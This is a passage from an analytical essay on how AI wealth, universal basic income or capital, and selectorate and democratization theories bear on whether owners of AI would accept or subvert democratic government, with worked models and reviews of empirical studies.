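But a company also needs somewhere to run its models. A large AI data centre contains many thousands of specialised chips and can use as much electricity as a city. Its owner can't move the building, the grid connection or a power station built to supply it, and a replacement site might wait years for enough power. The chips are easier to transport, but the United States has required licences to export the most advanced ones to China since 2022. An owner who wants to escape a tax can therefore take them only to countries the American government allows.

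Export controls weaken Boix's argument in another way. He expects owners to accept democracy when governments can't control the price of their assets or the income from them. A government that decides who may buy advanced chips has considerable influence over both, so the owners have good reason to care who wins elections. Boix himself mentions the more extreme possibility that AI could let the state plan the economy efficiently and replace markets, which would make control of the state far more important than it is now.

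Owners may be able to move their wealth more easily than their data centres. Freeman and Quinn point out that open financial markets let elites spread their investments across many countries, which reduces their stake in any one government. This applies to a pension fund with a few AI shares, but not to a founder whose fortune is mostly shares in one company. Selling once a tax becomes likely wouldn't protect the founder, because buyers would pay less for the shares.

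On balance, AI wealth looks less mobile than Boix assumed, at least while it depends on scarce chips and electricity. That makes it easier to tax and share, but also gives its owners more reason to want control of the government that taxes it.

The same difficulty affects Boix's proposal for sharing. He has reservations about universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, partly because it might discourage work and education. He suggests universal basic capital (UBC) instead. Each person would receive a fixed amount of capital at birth and, as an adult, could spend only the returns. A tax on robots could pay for it, provided their owners couldn't move them abroad. Boix would introduce the scheme only after AI had created a permanently unemployed class. By then the robots would already have owners who, like the landowners of Guatemala and Chile, would have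 time to see the reform coming.

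## How many supporters must a ruler pay, and does sharing raise their price?

Anyone who wanted to stop such a reform by force would need help from soldiers, officials and police. Selectorate theory focuses on these helpers. It assumes that every leader, elected or not, wants to stay in office and has to keep particular people satisfied to do so. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues used the theory to explain why autocrats last longer in office than democratic leaders, even though democracies usually provide better government.

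### Whom a leader has to please

The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, or a chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters a leader must keep to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine the coalition's size. If two parties compete for single-member districts, a prime minister needs half the votes in half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition a few generals and officials.

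The theory also applies to companies. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, treats shareholders as a selectorate. A founder who controls most of the votes hardly needs the other shareholders, but still needs staff to carry out instructions.

Leaders reward supporters with private goods, which only supporters receive, and public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has revenue of 1,000 and can either divide it among supporters or spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 2 to each person in the country. With 10 supporters, each could have 100 and would prefer the money. With 500 supporters, each could have 2 and would value the two options equally. With more than 500, supporters prefer the public good, so a leader who wants to keep them will provide clean water, which also benefits people whose support the leader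 doesn't need.

Equal cash payments do not have this advantage. If the country has 10,000 people, an equal dividend would give each person 0.1. A leader with 600 supporters could instead give each supporter 1.67 in cash, or provide the public good worth 2 to each, and they would prefer either to the dividend. By this logic, supporters would choose an equal dividend over private payments only if the coalition included everyone. The theory therefore explains public goods such as sewers and courts more easily than a universal basic income.

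Its account of taxes also differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which a poor majority taxes the rich. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) argues that leaders with small coalitions tax heavily. They act as "reverse Robin Hoods", taking from the general public and compensating their few supporters for the tax. A leader with a large coalition taxes less, because the supporters who receive the benefits also pay for them.

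### Why small coalitions are loyal

A challenger can offer the leader's supporters more than they get now, even all of the revenue, but can't credibly promise to keep paying them. Once in office, the new leader will find out which people are the most reliable supporters and pay only them. Someone who helped the challenger win has a W/S chance of being among them. The current leader has already chosen supporters this way, so those supporters can expect their rewards to continue.

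Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues turn this into a condition for survival. If we ignore personal feelings about the candidates, the leader must spend an amount m such that

v(m) = (1 − β)v(R) + β[(W/S)v(m) + (1 − W/S)u(m)]

R is total revenue, and β is again the weight people give to the future. When the leader spends m, a supporter gets v(m), while someone outside the coalition gets only u(m), the value of the public goods. The left-hand side is the value of staying loyal, and the right-hand side is the value of defecting. A defector benefits for one period from the challenger spending the whole budget, and then may or may not be kept in the coalition.

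Suppose all rewards are cash for supporters, who value every dollar equally, and β is 0.9. If the coalition is a hundredth of the selectorate, the leader can secure supporters' loyalty with about 10 percent of revenue and keep the rest. If it is half the selectorate, the leader must spend 18 percent. But if all rewards are public goods, people outside the coalition benefit as much as those inside it, so supporters lose nothing by defecting. The leader must then spend all the revenue to match the challenger's offer.

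This is why leaders prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. An autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections has both, since almost anyone could in principle replace a disloyal supporter. Members of a small coalition also want to keep it small, because new members would dilute their rewards. Once a coalition passes a certain size, though, its members gain from expanding it further, because the leader then has to spend more to keep their support.

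Sharing AI wealth affects what a leader must pay supporters by changing u(m), the position of people outside the coalition. Suppose everyone has a guaranteed income that no leader can touch, and supporters receive cash on top. Suppose also that the coalition is a hundredth of the selectorate, the challenger could pay each supporter $1 million for one year, and each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. If the guaranteed income is $10,000, the leader can keep each supporter loyal with an extra $5,900 a year. If it is $100,000, the extra payment rises to about $27,400, because losing their place would no longer make supporters poor.

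A guaranteed income raises the amount a ruler already in power must pay for loyalty. Dictators would find it harder to keep their supporters, but officials who serve a lawful government would also be less afraid of changing sides.

Sharing could also lead a ruler to narrow the ruling coalition if it makes the public less likely to revolt. Smith (2022) describes a later version of the theory in which leaders widen their coalition when they mainly fear a revolt and narrow it when they mainly fear a coup. The first prediction fits Britain's extensions of the vote. The second suggests that a leader who has calmed the public with generous payments might worry mainly about rivals inside the government, and so share power with fewer people.

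### How well the theory fits the evidence

Countries with large winning coalitions tend to have better schools and healthier people. They also tend to be democratic in other ways, with free newspapers and independent courts, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size is responsible. *The Logic of Political Survival* reported that coalition size mattered after controlling for democracy.

In their paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a mistake in the book's control for democracy. Coalition size and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8 in the book's data, so much of the difference between countries could be due to either. The book controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict. This attributed all the overlap to coalition size, exactly as if the book had left democracy out.

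When Clarke and Stone used the actual values of the democracy scores and other controls, such as national income, 28 of the book's 70 estimates lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest. The corrected estimate was less than a quarter of that.

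Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), published in the same journal, they controlled directly for other elements of democracy and found that coalition size still had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

The measurements were crude. Coalition size (W) could take only five values and selectorate size (S) only three. W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so the data couldn't separate the effect of a small coalition from the effect of supporters being easy to replace. This is a serious gap because, in the theory, the price of loyalty depends on both.

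In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a finer measure of coalition size from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. They compared it with eight common indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally fit the policy data better, including within autocracies alone and democracies alone. This is encouraging for the theory, although a better fit does not prove that coalition size causes the differences in policy.

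Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the concepts work in dictatorships at all. They point out that many autocracies have no meaningful formal rules for replacing a leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

Autocracies with equally small coalitions can also behave very differently. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more likely than democracies to start international conflicts. Those insiders can hold a leader to account, but nobody around a personalist dictator has the power to do so. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him in 1964 partly because, unlike Stalin, he did not control the Soviet secret police.

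*Making Autocracy Work* (2007) similarly argues that supporters will remove a bad leader only if their own power does not depend too much on that leader. Contrary to the usual prediction, *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* argues that a dictator is safer sharing power with many people than with a few, because a large group finds it hard to agree.

These objections weaken the theory's ability to predict policy from two numbers. They do less to weaken its explanation of why supporters stay loyal, which requires only that supporters have something to lose and cannot trust a challenger to replace it. But the objections suggest that the number of supporters is a poor measure of how constrained a ruler is. Ten officials who can meet privately and would keep their jobs under a new leader may restrain a ruler more than a thousand who cannot meet privately and would lose their jobs.

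### What it takes to recruit a plotter

Selectorate theory includes no special penalty for backing a challenger who loses. That assumption fits elections better than plots, where losers may go to prison. To judge whether sharing wealth would deter people from joining a plot, we need to include what they would risk by joining.

Consider an officer who can refuse to take part and keep a safe income. If the officer joins and the plot fails, their income falls to $20,000 a year. If it succeeds, it rises to $1 billion a year. The officer should join if the chance of success is greater than

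[u(safe) − u(failure)] / [u(success) − u(failure)]

where u is the satisfaction the officer gets from each income.

The answer depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as their income rises, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. At 0, every extra dollar adds the same satisfaction. At 1, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table shows the chance of success needed to tempt the officer when sharing raises the safe income from $50,000 to $1 million.

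| Relative risk aversion | Safe income of $50,000 | Safe income of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8% | 36% |
| 2 | 60% | 98% |

Sharing makes recruitment harder in every row, but in the first row it makes no practical difference. Someone who values every dollar equally would give up a million-dollar income for a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Few people are like this, but a plotter can look for them. In the last row, people would join a plot with somewhat better than even odds if there were no sharing, but with sharing they would join only if it were almost certain to work.

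The same calculation gives the income a plotter must promise an accomplice. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income and the plot has a 50 percent chance of success, an officer earning $50,000 a year would join for a promised $125,000 a year. An officer earning $1 million would want $50 million. A plotter who needed a thousand officers would therefore have to promise $50 billion a year in total if they each earned $1 million, compared with $125 million if they each earned $50,000.

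A richer economy would also let the plotter promise more. If the prize, like safe incomes, grew twentyfold, to $20 billion, the required chance in the logarithmic case would be 28 percent instead of 36, still far above the original 8 percent.

What a failed plotter gets to keep matters much more. Suppose the officer's $1 million includes a universal payment of $400,000 that continues even after a conviction for treason. Failure now costs the officer 60 percent of their income, the same proportion as when they earned $50,000. With a risk aversion of 2, the required chance of success drops from 98 percent to 60 percent. In the logarithmic case, it drops from 36 percent to 12 percent. Sharing wealth therefore deters plotters only if they would lose their share by failing. That is a problem for people who want payments that no government can take away, although the prospect of prison might still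 deter plotters who would keep their money.

A large prize can also cause trouble between plotters. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model in which a ruler chooses a deputy who might later seize power. When holding power is very lucrative, the ruler may be better off without a regular deputy, because keeping one loyal would cost too much. Similarly, a plotter who promises accomplices a billion dollars each has to consider that one of them might try to take everything.

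### Fear, belief and near-certain success

The officer in this example can safely refuse whether or not the plot succeeds. Real officers often lack that safety, because plotters who win may punish those who refused to help. Suppose the winners would also reduce a refuser's income to $20,000. With a safe income of $1 million and a risk aversion of 2, the chance of success needed to tempt the officer falls from 98 percent to 49 percent.

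If people face the same penalty for joining a failed plot as for refusing to join a successful one, they do best by backing the likely winner, much as Naunihal Singh describes soldiers doing in real coups. However much wealth was shared, a plot with more than a 50 percent chance of success would still be worth joining, unless people's safe incomes were larger than the prize itself. Sharing would still help to discourage people who expect a plot to fail.

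Raising an officer's safe income also does less to deter him as a plot becomes more certain to succeed, because joining is less of a gamble. In the logarithmic case, again assuming that refusing is safe, the officer on $1 million wants $50 million to join a plot with a 50 percent chance of success, about $1.5 million at 90 percent, and only $1.04 million at 99 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, no sum is large enough at 95 percent, but just under $2 million is enough at 99 percent.

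Some people would join a plot without being paid. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include this in their model as affinity, which ranges from friendship with a leader to shared ideology. They keep it small so that they can study the effects of institutions, and note that if it were large enough, leaders could win support without offering any benefits. Plotters would approach such people first. If 1 percent of 10,000 suitable officers believed strongly in the cause, a plotter could recruit 100 of them without offering more than their dividend.

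Loyalty to a constitution can lead an officer to refuse any offer, and raising the price of support through sharing does not make such an officer more reliable. Sharing therefore matters most for people who have no strong commitment to either side and might be open to an offer.

A plot also needs secrecy, which depends on how many people the plotter approaches and how likely each one is to report it. Suppose each person has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is 86 percent if the plotter approaches 3 people, 60 percent for 10 people, and less than 1 percent for 100. If sharing doubled each person's chance of reporting, the chance of secrecy would fall to 35 percent for 10 people, but only to 73 percent for 3. Making each accomplice harder to recruit therefore gives less protection when a plot needs fewer of them, perhaps because AI can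 do their work.

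## Did democracy really come from conflict over income?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has three steps: a threat leads to a concession, the concession is the vote, and the new voters tax the rich. Britain in 1867 fits this account fairly well, but a single country chosen because it fits is weak evidence. Researchers have since tested each step on many more cases.

### How many transitions fit the theory

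Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined why rulers yielded power in every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000. They used two standard datasets. CGV defines a country as democratic if it fills its highest offices through contested elections, and it lists 65 transitions for the period. Polity scores countries from −10 to 10, and Haggard and Kaufman counted a rise to 6 or more as a transition, which gave 57 transitions.

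Haggard and Kaufman wrote a short history of each case and called it a distributive conflict transition if it met two conditions. First, poorer people, or parties and unions acting for them, had mobilized over economic grievances and threatened the rulers' hold on office. Second, the rising cost of repression had pushed the rulers to compromise or leave. In practice, this usually meant that the rulers retreated soon after mass protests.

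About 55 percent of the CGV transitions and 58 percent of the Polity ones met this test. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) extended the data to 2008 and found lower shares, with 42 of 79 CGV transitions (53 percent) and 36 of 73 Polity transitions (49 percent) meeting the test.

Even these figures overstate the support for the theory, because Haggard and Kaufman deliberately counted doubtful cases in its favor. They code Armenia's transition in 1991 as distributive, although the protesters were mainly nationalists in a territorial dispute with Azerbaijan and economic grievances seem to have played no significant part. In Niger, the pressure on the military ruler came mostly from a union of 39,000 civil servants and a student union that represented about 6 percent of the school-age population. Both were resisting spending cuts demanded by the International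 Monetary Fund. They were hardly an elite, but they weren't the poor majority in the model either. Haggard and Kaufman list 17 doubtful cases in the CGV data. Without them, the share of distributive transitions falls from 55 to 29 percent.

The predictions about inequality did worse. Boix expects few transitions to democracy in very unequal countries, as do Acemoglu and Robinson. Haggard and Kaufman ranked developing countries on three measures of inequality and divided them into thirds. Depending on the measure, the most unequal third accounted for 29 to 34 percent of transitions, about the third one would expect if inequality made no difference.

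Between 57 and 75 percent of the transitions in the most unequal third of countries involved distributive conflict, in which the poor pressed for change. Brazil and Bolivia were in that third on all three measures of inequality, and both became democratic under pressure from below.

Haggard and Kaufman suspect that organization matters more than inequality. Workers' movements with long histories took part in the transitions in Argentina, Brazil, Poland, South Africa and South Korea, and led some of them. In many poorer African countries, the poor worked on farms or in informal jobs and had few organizations of their own, so better-off city dwellers did most of the protesting. *Who Revolts?* similarly argues that opposition movements are most likely to bring democracy when industrial workers or the urban middle classes dominate them.

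### Rulers who left without a push from the poor

In the remaining cases, the pressure came from somewhere else or hardly existed. American forces removed the rulers of Grenada and Panama. Haiti's military ruler negotiated his exit in 1994 as an international force of 21,000 prepared to land. In several African countries, aid donors threatened to withhold money.

Elsewhere, one part of the elite challenged another. In Paraguay, the second-in-command overthrew the dictator, Alfredo Stroessner, in 1989, and his allies in the ruling party hoped that a regime less centred on one man would keep them in power. In Mexico, the main challengers were business leaders and an opposition party that wanted less redistribution.

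Some rulers opened up politics because they expected to control what followed. Turkey's generals crushed the violent factions of left and right, blocked most of the new parties and kept a veto over important policies before they allowed an election in 1983. Chile's outgoing military government reserved Senate seats for people it chose. Rulers who expect to keep their wealth and influence after an election have less reason to prevent one.

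Such cases are common. Leaving aside foreign invasions, Haggard and colleagues sort nearly all the elite-led transitions in their two datasets into three groups. Rival elites ousted the rulers in 15 cases, the rulers began the change themselves in 18, and in 20 the rulers gradually came to respect elections or constitutional limits they had already created.

The same method gives the theory even less support in cases where democracy collapsed. Haggard and Kaufman looked for "elite-reaction" reversions, in which elites overthrew a government that was redistributing wealth or kept such a government from taking office. They found 4 among the 19 reversions in the CGV dataset and 8 among the 20 in Polity. In a few other cases, such as Ghana in 1981, the new ruler appealed to the poor against the elite. Most of the rest came from quarrels within the elite or the army, or from general anger at a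 failing government.

This method mainly detects visible protest, so it can miss cases where a ruler reforms early, out of fear, and never faces a riot. Haggard and Kaufman counted unrealized threats only where people had recently mobilized for democracy, because the poor are a potential threat almost everywhere. Some of the transitions they classified as elite-led may therefore have involved more fear than the record shows.

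### Does fear make elites give way?

Fear of revolution is hard to observe directly, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions in other countries as a proxy. A nearby revolution suggests to both rulers and radicals that one could succeed at home. It is also less likely than a local riot to be a by-product of the pressures already pushing the country towards reform.

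A study of Europe from 1820 to 1938 found that one additional revolution abroad was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. The estimates took account of national income, education, urbanization and war. In Denmark, for example, the king offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace in March 1848, within days of street fighting in Vienna and Berlin.

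Revolutions and suffrage reforms might both have resulted from the spread of liberal ideas. To check this, Aidt and Jensen controlled for how many of about 370 influential liberal and radical figures, including John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo, came from each country and how many were living there each year. The link between foreign revolutions and voting rights did not weaken. Some unmeasured influence could still explain the link, but they calculated that it would have to be at least two and a half times as strong as everything they had measured.

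Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for the same effect within a single country. In March 1831, the House of Commons approved the bill that became Britain's first Reform Act by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey needed a safer majority and obtained a new election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. Farm labourers had rioted across much of the English countryside, in what are called the Swing riots, after the previous election was held in the summer of 1830.

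Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the reforming Whigs and their Radical allies, after adjusting for past results and local conditions. Nearby riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the rioting. This makes it less likely that the riots broke out in places that already leaned towards the Whigs.

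On this estimate, the riots raised the reformers' average share of seats from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the actual increase, to 56.6 percent, although by these figures it is closer to two fifths. They also made a second estimate, using the fact that the riots spread along the main roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. If a constituency's distance from Sevenoaks affected its vote only through the number of riots there, they can use that distance to isolate the riots' effect. This method produced effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

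Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes this result. Saiegh argues that the larger estimates come from assuming that riots had the same effect everywhere and that each additional riot mattered as much as the last. The paper concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs.

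If the riots added only 5.2 points, the reformers would still have won about 51 percent of English seats without them. The claim that the riots gave the reformers their majority therefore depends on the larger estimates, which are the ones in dispute.

Aidt and Franck also acknowledge that the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Whig government put down the riots by force and enfranchised people with more property. Whig leaders had wanted to enfranchise "respectable" property owners long before the riots, partly because they expected those people to support them. At most, the riots helped the Whigs win over voters who had previously resisted reform, but they did not force an elite to share power with the people threatening it.

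Roger Congleton, an economist who studies constitutional reform, objects more broadly that nineteenth-century governments extended the vote through existing constitutional procedures, often without a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. Aidt, Leon and colleagues reply in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that the threat of revolution is what matters, and that it leads to reform only if slower changes, such as industrialization and rising incomes, have already brought a country close to reform. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always explain a failed protest by saying that the country was not ready.

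Their best evidence from outside Europe comes from sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Droughts there led to riots, and those riots raised the probability of democratic change by an estimated 16.7 percentage points. Because governments don't cause droughts, the riots are unlikely to be merely a symptom of reform already under way. But a drought can also weaken a government in other ways, for example by reducing its revenue, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of the riots.

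Together, these studies are good evidence that unrest often pushes rulers to make concessions. The evidence is strongest for Europe before the Second World War. For the late twentieth century, Haggard and Kaufman's cases suggest that mass pressure was one common cause among several.

### Do new voters redistribute?

*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) tested the last step of the theory. It followed 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared those that became democratic with those that did not. Acemoglu had developed the theory with Robinson, another of the co-authors, so the two were testing their own prediction.

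Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy was associated with a long-run increase of about 16 percent in tax revenue as a share of national income, so a country that had collected 20 percent of its income in taxes would eventually collect about 23 percent. More children also attended secondary school. But they found no robust effect on inequality, since some measures fell in some versions of the analysis and others did not. Data on inequality are poor, which could hide a modest effect. They present their results as correlations, not as proof of what democracy causes.

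Higher taxes don't always reduce inequality, and voters don't always demand higher taxes when inequality is greater. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size. The groups earn 2, 3 and 7 in one society and 0, 4 and 8 in another, so average income is 4 in both. A tax whose revenue is shared equally benefits people who earn less than the average. In the first society the middle group earns 3, so it joins the poor in voting for the tax. In the second it earns exactly the average and gains nothing, so it votes against any tax, even though that society is more unequal.

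The middle group may also direct public spending to itself. For instance, a new democracy that taxes everyone to fund universities could raise much more revenue but do little for the poor.

Another explanation is elite capture, in which the rich lose formal control of government but keep their influence over it. They can spend more on lobbying, take over political parties, control the local police or pay armed groups. Acemoglu and colleagues found that inequality tended to rise after democratization in countries where a few people owned most of the land, and they interpret this rise as a sign of capture. Owners of AI companies who lost formal power would have some of the same options, and possibly far more money to spend.

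In some countries, elections changed very little. Haggard and Kaufman note that the elected governments of Guatemala after 1986 and Honduras after 1982 intensified repression of movements demanding redistribution.

Even a fair democracy can produce new inequality by giving people new opportunities. Apartheid kept most black South Africans out of skilled jobs and business. When those barriers fell, some people could benefit much sooner than others, so incomes probably became more unequal among the people the old regime had held back. Inequality rose in South Africa after 1990 and in the former Soviet bloc after 1989. This kind of increase is not a sign that the rich have captured the government.

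Some dictators also redistribute, so dictatorships and democracies differ less in this respect. The Shah of Iran gave land to peasants in 1963, partly to free himself from the landed elite, and Peru's military government carried out land reform a few years later.

Representation had clearer effects on spending in Imperial Russia. In 1864, Tsar Alexander II created elected local assemblies, called zemstva, which could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats went to peasants, rural landowners and urban property owners in each district. Peasants held about 41 percent of the seats on average and had a majority in only 8 of 365 districts. Dower and colleagues, citing earlier work by their coauthor Steven Nafziger, report that assemblies with more peasant members taxed the nobility more and spent more on public services. Peasants did not need a majority to affect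 the budget because they could often find allies among progressive nobles.

### Why the vote and not something else?

The theory is weakest in explaining why rulers who make concessions extend the vote. Frightened rulers may well do so more often, but they may also pay people or repress them more often. Aidt and Jensen leave payments out of their model, so their results cannot show that elites chose the vote because nobody trusted them to keep paying. Testing that explanation requires comparing people who threatened elites often with people who rarely did.

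Dower and colleagues made this comparison with the Russian assemblies. For each district, they measured the share of years between 1851 and 1863 in which peasants caused a recorded disturbance. Acemoglu and Robinson's paradox implies that more frequent unrest should have brought peasants fewer seats, and it did. The difference was small in a simple comparison, with peasants' share of seats about one percentage point lower in a district at the 75th percentile of unrest than in one at the 25th.

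Historical records miss many disturbances, which can make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Dower and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using only the differences in unrest linked to serfdom, since districts with more serfs had more unrest. With this method, the same comparison showed the peasants' share falling from 48.3 to 38.5 percent. Using religious divisions instead of serfdom gave broadly similar results. The serfdom estimate would be misleading if serfdom also affected the number of seats in another way, for instance if nobles were more powerful where they had owned more serfs. Dower and colleagues think this is unlikely, because officials in St Petersburg set the number of seats and local nobles had little direct influence on the decision.

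The commitment explanation also implies that unrest should have increased spending more in districts without assemblies, because frequent unrest would have been the peasants' best guarantee that the government would keep providing benefits. Dower and colleagues tested this using the growth of rural schools between 1860 and 1880 and found the opposite, with a more negative relationship between unrest and new schools in the districts without assemblies. Peasants received fewer assembly seats in districts where they had rebelled often, and rebellious peasants in districts without assemblies do not seem to have received schools instead.

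A simpler explanation is that officials did not want to give power to people they feared. In Solikamskii, one of the most turbulent districts, they gave the landed gentry more seats than there were eligible nobles to fill. In two peaceful districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, they let peasants dominate the assembly. This reluctance would produce the pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson predict even if there were no commitment problem.

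More recent transitions pose a different problem for the theory. Several of the countries where Haggard and Kaufman find the clearest distributive conflict, including Argentina and South Korea, became democratic even though they had strong labour movements. The theory implies that governments should have found well-organized workers the easiest to buy off, as Bismarck tried to do.

A defender of the theory could answer that some of these governments had little left to offer. Argentina's military rulers faced a severe economic crisis in 1981 and general strikes in 1982, then lost the Falklands War that June. When mass protests resumed, the navy and air force left the junta, and the army began to negotiate elections. On that reading, the generals gave up power because they could no longer pay people or rely on force, whether or not anyone would have believed their promises.

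## What if new fortunes, not the poor, bring democracy?

In the theories so far, the rich grant democracy to avoid a revolt and overthrow it when it costs them too much. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, argue that a factory owner who gets rich under a landed aristocracy has more to fear from the aristocrats than from the poor, because the aristocrats already hold power and can tax or confiscate as they like. Such people want a parliament and courts that can restrain the government, and as their fortunes grow they become strong enough to demand them.

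If this is right, people who grow rich from AI might defend limits on power for selfish reasons, whether or not they share their wealth.

### When a rising class rebels

The model has three groups. A landed elite governs, takes a share t_A of everyone else's income and provides nothing in return. The bourgeoisie owns little land but earns much of the income from industry. The masses are poor and, in the basic version, can't organize a revolt on their own. If the bourgeoisie wins power, it sets up a partial democracy in which everyone pays the same tax rate, t_P, and the money goes to public goods. A member of the bourgeoisie with income y gains by rebelling if

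p[(t_A − t_P)y + V] > c

Here p is the chance of winning, V is what the public goods are worth to that person, and c is the cost of fighting.

Suppose the elite takes 40 percent of income, while a partial democracy would take 20 percent and provide public goods worth 10 to each person. Fighting costs 10. Someone who earns 50 would gain 20 from a victory, but with a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected gain is only 5, less than the cost of fighting. If industry booms and the same person earns 100, victory would bring 30. The bourgeoisie can now also fund a stronger rebellion, and if its chance of winning rises to one in two, the expected gain is 15, more than the cost of fighting. The landed elite can make the same calculation and may prefer to give way peacefully.

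Growth of this kind makes incomes more unequal, because most people stay poor while the bourgeoisie grows richer. Ansell and Samuels therefore predict that income inequality makes democracy more likely. They predict that land inequality makes it less likely, because where a few families own most of the land, the bourgeoisie is weaker and the landowners have more to lose from taxes on an asset they can't move.

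### Testing the prediction

Ansell and Samuels tested both predictions on data from 1850 to 1993. They measured income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. A rise from near the lowest Gini in the data to near the highest made a transition to democracy in any given year four to six times more likely. A similar rise in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely.

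They found no support for Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that moderately unequal countries democratize most often. When they fitted a curve that allowed the likelihood of democratization to fall at high inequality, it kept rising up to a Gini of about 0.53, which is higher than in most autocracies.

These effects are large but not very secure. Both lost statistical significance in one of the strictest tests, which looked only at changes within each country and removed anything that affected all countries in the same year. That test also had a third fewer cases, so it may have been too weak to detect them. In a second dataset, for 1955 to 2004, income inequality had only a marginally significant effect on transitions and land inequality had no significant effect, although both results held up better when Ansell and Samuels scored democracy on a sliding scale. The weaker post-war results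 fit Haggard and Kaufman's finding that inequality made little difference to transitions between 1980 and 2000.

A Gini coefficient also doesn't measure who is rich. It can be the same whether the wealth belongs to manufacturers with no influence at court or to the ruler's friends, but the theory predicts pressure for democracy only from the manufacturers.

### Britain's new towns

Ansell and Samuels contrast Britain in 1867 with China in 1880. Britain's Gini coefficient was 0.51 and China's only 0.24, because nearly everyone in China was poor and about 2 percent of people belonged to the middle or upper class. Britain had large urban middle classes with something to protect.

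Before the Reform Act of 1832, some places with as few as 100 voters elected members of Parliament, while Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no representative of its own. A Parliament of landowners kept the Corn Laws, duties on imported grain that raised food prices, helping landowners at the expense of manufacturers and their workers. The 1832 act gave the vote to much of the middle class, and Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. This is roughly what the theory predicts, if a tariff counts as a mild form of expropriation.

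The theory fits the 1867 act less easily, because that act enfranchised urban workers. In an interview for the Oxford Politics Blog's *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell answers that working-class incomes in most countries were well above the median, so these workers also had something to lose. But the middle class already had the vote by then, and its fear of the aristocracy doesn't explain why it would extend the vote to its own employees.

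In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) suggest, as selectorate theory does, that politicians who need only a few votes win them with private favours, but promise public goods when they need many. They add that much of the elite may prefer a wider vote, because under a narrow one the favours go to somebody else.

In their example, each citizen has 1 unit of money, and only half the citizens, the elite, can vote. A party can collect all the money and either spend it on a public good worth 3 to every citizen or hand it out to chosen voters. If its rival promises the public good, a party can win by offering slightly more than 3 units each to just under a third of the population, which is about two thirds of the voters. The remaining third of the elite pays its taxes and gets nothing.

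Once everyone can vote, the same bribe wins only a third of the votes, so both parties promise the public good and every member of the elite gets 3. Two thirds of the elite are no worse off and the rest are much better off, although nobody has threatened them.

The example works only if the public good is worth between 2 and 4. Below 2, the elite would do better to divide all the money among its own members. Above 4, politicians would provide the public good even with a narrow electorate. In the fuller model, some of the elite lose from reform, but a majority of them can still favour it.

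Victorian cities badly needed public goods. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years. Epidemics that began in poor districts spread to rich ones, and money could not protect a wealthy family from a contaminated water supply. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Meanwhile, spending on poor relief fell from about 2 percent of national income in 1820 to under 1 percent for most of the century.

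Until the 1890s, when transfers began to grow, this timing fits Lizzeri and Persico's explanation better than a simple one in which new voters tax the rich. They argue that their explanation works without fear of revolt, but they don't claim such fear was irrelevant.

In their model, if a government provides no public goods and only moves money around, the whole elite opposes a wider vote, because each new voter takes a share of the same total. A state whose main task was to tax AI companies and pay out dividends would come close to this case. Its elite would have more reason to value a broad electorate if the state also provided something even the rich couldn't buy privately, such as protection from engineered pandemics.

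### Whom do AI owners fear?

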